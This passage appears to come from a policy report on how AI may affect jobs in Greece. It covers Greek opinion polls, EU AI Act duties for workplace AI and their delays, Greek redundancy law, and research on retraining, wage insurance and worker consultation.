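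The Paper reports that MARC also concluded that AI use had outpaced skills and organised training. The conclusion is plausible, but training companies presented the survey and would benefit if employers believed it.

The training workers need depends on what happens to their jobs. A bookkeeper who learns to use AI well is prepared for a job in which AI assists with the work. But if the employer then needs three bookkeepers instead of five, two of them need a different occupation, and a course in using AI may not help them find one.

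More than 80% of respondents expected occupations based on intellectual work to suffer most, while 43% expected changes in manual ones. About 60% expected AI to create new industries and occupations. Since three in four expected a net loss of jobs, at least 35% must have expected both, if the same people answered both questions. For them, retraining could make sense even though they don't expect enough new jobs for everyone.

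### What Greeks want from regulation

According to diaNEOsis, about eight in ten respondents in May preferred stricter regulation of AI to protect citizens from unwanted effects, while the rest preferred less regulation. Nine in ten agreed that labels should be compulsory on AI-generated images and video. Support for better education in using AI was probably broad too, but no percentage is confirmed.

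The 80% isn't evidence of support for any particular labour policy. A respondent could want stricter rules because of deepfakes, surveillance or children's use of chatbots and have no opinion about redundancies. Respondents who were thinking of jobs might still disagree about whether to tax automation, pay for retraining or make dismissals harder, and the question left out the cost of these policies. The wording may also have raised the figure, because it gave a reason for choosing regulation.

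In Eteron's 2024 poll, only 18% wanted the state to slow the adoption of AI in workplaces. That is about 60 points below the share who want stricter rules. The two polls had different samples and dates, but the gap suggests that many people who want stricter rules don't want less AI at work.

In the October wave, over half of respondents rejected using AI to hire, appraise or dismiss workers, and 65% rejected it for dismissals. Yet 85% thought companies would make decisions with AI in future. At least half of respondents must therefore have rejected AI in dismissals while expecting companies to use it for some decisions.

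Respondents also expected AI to do more for companies than for workers. Six in ten foresaw benefits for innovation, costs and productivity, but respondents were more pessimistic about careers, pay rises and job security, especially those who don't use AI.

### What the AI Act requires of employers

The 65% objected to AI helping to decide whom to dismiss. That is different from dismissing someone because AI now does their work, and the EU's AI Act covers only the first.

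The Act classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to select job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate workers. Some tools that do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files, are exempt, but not if they build profiles of people. An employer using a high-risk system must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs
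- have it overseen by people with the training and authority to overrule it
- make sure that any data the employer feeds into it are relevant
- keep the system's automatic records for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace
- tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the employer to explain what part the AI played. If a supermarket chain's software ranks 400 applicants and the chain rejects the bottom 350, a rejected applicant could ask how the ranking influenced the result. The Act doesn't entitle applicants to the job or let workers veto the software.

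These duties have not started. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. A brochure on AI ethics and law that diaNEOsis (2026) published in July still gave 2 August 2026 as the date for most of it. The European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 to make compliance less burdensome, and the resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and staff management, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

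The effects of the delay may last longer than 16 months. Under the original Act, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An employer that installs recruitment software in 2027 and leaves it unchanged might therefore never have to meet these duties for that software.

Two other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also introduced a duty for companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, which is the nearest the Act comes to requiring training. The Commission proposed moving this duty to governments, and it is unconfirmed whether the final amendment did so. The duty was meant to help staff use AI competently rather than prepare them for another job.

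Greece's Law 4961 of 2022 fills part of the gap. Before first using AI that affects decisions about hiring, working conditions or evaluation, a private employer must inform each worker or applicant, including about the factors behind the decisions. The AI Act lets countries and collective agreements go further in protecting workers.

### When AI is the reason for the dismissal

The AI Act does not regulate redundancies caused by AI. Suppose a telephone company introduces an AI system that answers customers' questions and then dismisses 40 of its 200 call-centre staff. The Act has no rule about whether the company may do this, how much notice it must give or whether it must retrain anyone. If the company uses software to choose the 40, the Act covers that software.

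Ordinary employment law covers dismissals whatever their cause, including AI. Greek employers must pay severance to most permanent staff they dismiss. Under Greek rules that implement an EU directive, firms with at least 20 employees must also inform and consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies. In a firm with 20 to 150 staff, seven or more dismissals in a month count as collective. A firm can stay below the threshold by spreading its cuts over several months.

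More importantly, these rules apply only when somebody loses a job. In the Danish payroll study, firms that adopted AI ended up with fewer staff because they hired less, not because they laid people off. A graduate whom a firm would otherwise have hired gets no severance pay or consultation. If AI reduces employment in Greece in the same way, redundancy law will not cover most of the loss.

### Training and strategy in Greece

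According to Eteron, Greece took its first steps towards a national AI strategy in 2021, with a government plan for digital transformation covering 2020 to 2025. The plan set out the country's needs in public infrastructure, digital skills training and the use of technology across the economy. It appeared before ChatGPT, so the digital skills it covers are unlikely to match what an office worker needs now.

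Later initiatives have focused more on building AI. In November 2024 an advisory committee chaired by Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a blueprint for Greece's AI transformation. Before the end of that year the government announced that Greece would host one of seven new EU "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and expertise. This may create skilled jobs and help small firms adopt AI, but it does little directly for a 50-year-old clerk whose tasks are disappearing.

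That clerk is more likely to deal with DYPA, the public employment service, which pays unemployment benefit and funds vocational training. DYPA also runs a fund called LAEK. Employers pay 0.24% of wages into it and can recover the cost of approved courses. For an employee earning €1,500 a month, with the usual 14 payments a year, the contribution is about €50 a year, which might pay for a short online course but not for retraining in a new occupation.

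The capacity, budget and completion figures for DYPA's AI courses are unconfirmed. These figures matter more than whether a programme exists. If DYPA offered 50,000 places, for example, it would reach fewer than one in ten of the roughly half a million workers who fear for their jobs within a year.

Greek firms have long been among the least likely in the EU to train their staff. A firm with four employees can't easily spare one for a week of training, and the 760,000 self-employed people without staff have no employer to send them on a course. How much AI training Greek employers provide is unconfirmed, as are the unions' specific demands on AI and whether any Greek collective agreement covers AI.

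### Does retraining help?

Retraining helps on average, but less than its supporters often imply. *What Works?*, by the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018), combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes. Training raised participants' chance of having a job by about two percentage points in the first year after the programme, and by nearly seven points after that. The early effect is small partly because people look for work less while they are on a course.

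If 50 of 100 trainees would have found work anyway, a seven-point effect means that 57 do. The programme then trains about 14 people for each additional person in work, and 43 of the 100 still have no job. This can be worth the money if the course is cheap and the jobs last, but it would be little comfort to most people who fear for their jobs.

Most participants in these studies were unemployed for ordinary reasons. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is closer to AI, because it follows American workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. A federal programme offered them training and longer unemployment payments if an official approved their group's application. Some officials were more lenient than others, so whether a borderline group got help was largely luck. Hyman could therefore compare similar workers who did and did not get help.

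Over ten years, workers who got the help earned about $50,000 more in total, but by the end of the decade they were no longer earning more per year. The study can't fully separate the effect of the training from that of the payments, which gave people time to train and to look for a better job.

For comparison, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms lost about 25% of their annual earnings over the long term. At that rate, someone who had earned $40,000 a year would lose $100,000 over ten years. An extra $50,000 would make up half of that loss.

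Retraining may help workers displaced by AI less than those displaced by trade, for two reasons. Trade destroyed jobs in particular industries and left most others alone, so it was fairly clear what people should train for, and with AI it is less clear. AI may also be able to do the new occupation by the time someone has finished a two-year course in it.

Retraining also does more to match people with jobs than to create jobs. If Greece had 1,000 vacancies for electricians and nobody qualified to fill them, training 1,000 clerks could put all of them in work. With only 100 vacancies, most of them would not find work or would take jobs from other electricians. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) found a similar problem with a French programme that helped young graduates look for work. Participants did better, but partly at the expense of graduates who had not been helped. So if the three in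 four Greeks who expect a net loss of jobs are right, retraining can affect who gets the remaining jobs, but can't replace all the lost ones.

### Income support and consultation

Income support lets people who can retrain finish a course instead of taking the first job available, and it helps those for whom no course will lead to a job. The standard Greek unemployment benefit is a flat sum paid for between five and twelve months. That is too short for many qualifications, and the sum replaces little of a good salary.

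Naftemporiki also quotes Vogiatzis calling work "the gateway to an entire system of rights". People who lose their job in Greece may also lose pension contributions and, eventually, other protection tied to employment. Vogiatzis wants protecting employment to remain a priority and argues that displacement and temporary unemployment require broad social dialogue and policies that go beyond technology.

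Wage insurance pays people only once they have a new job, which avoids much of the usual objection to income support, that it makes people slower to return to work. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied an American scheme for people aged 50 and over that covered half of the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. It brought people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings. Under the same formula, a Greek clerk whose pay fell from €1,600 a month to €1,200 would receive €200 a month. The scheme wouldn't help someone who couldn't find a job, so it would need to come on top of unemployment benefit.

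Employers can consult workers before anyone loses a job. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports that training and consultation are each associated with better outcomes for workers. This may not be cause and effect, because employers that consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways. The surveys also date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and did not include Greece.

There are other reasons to consult workers besides that correlation. Workers know which of their tasks AI can do badly without a manager noticing, and they can agree with their employer on measures the law doesn't require, such as moving clerks to other work as colleagues retire or continuing to hire trainees. But most small Greek firms have no union or works council to negotiate this, so reaching them would probably take industry-wide agreements.
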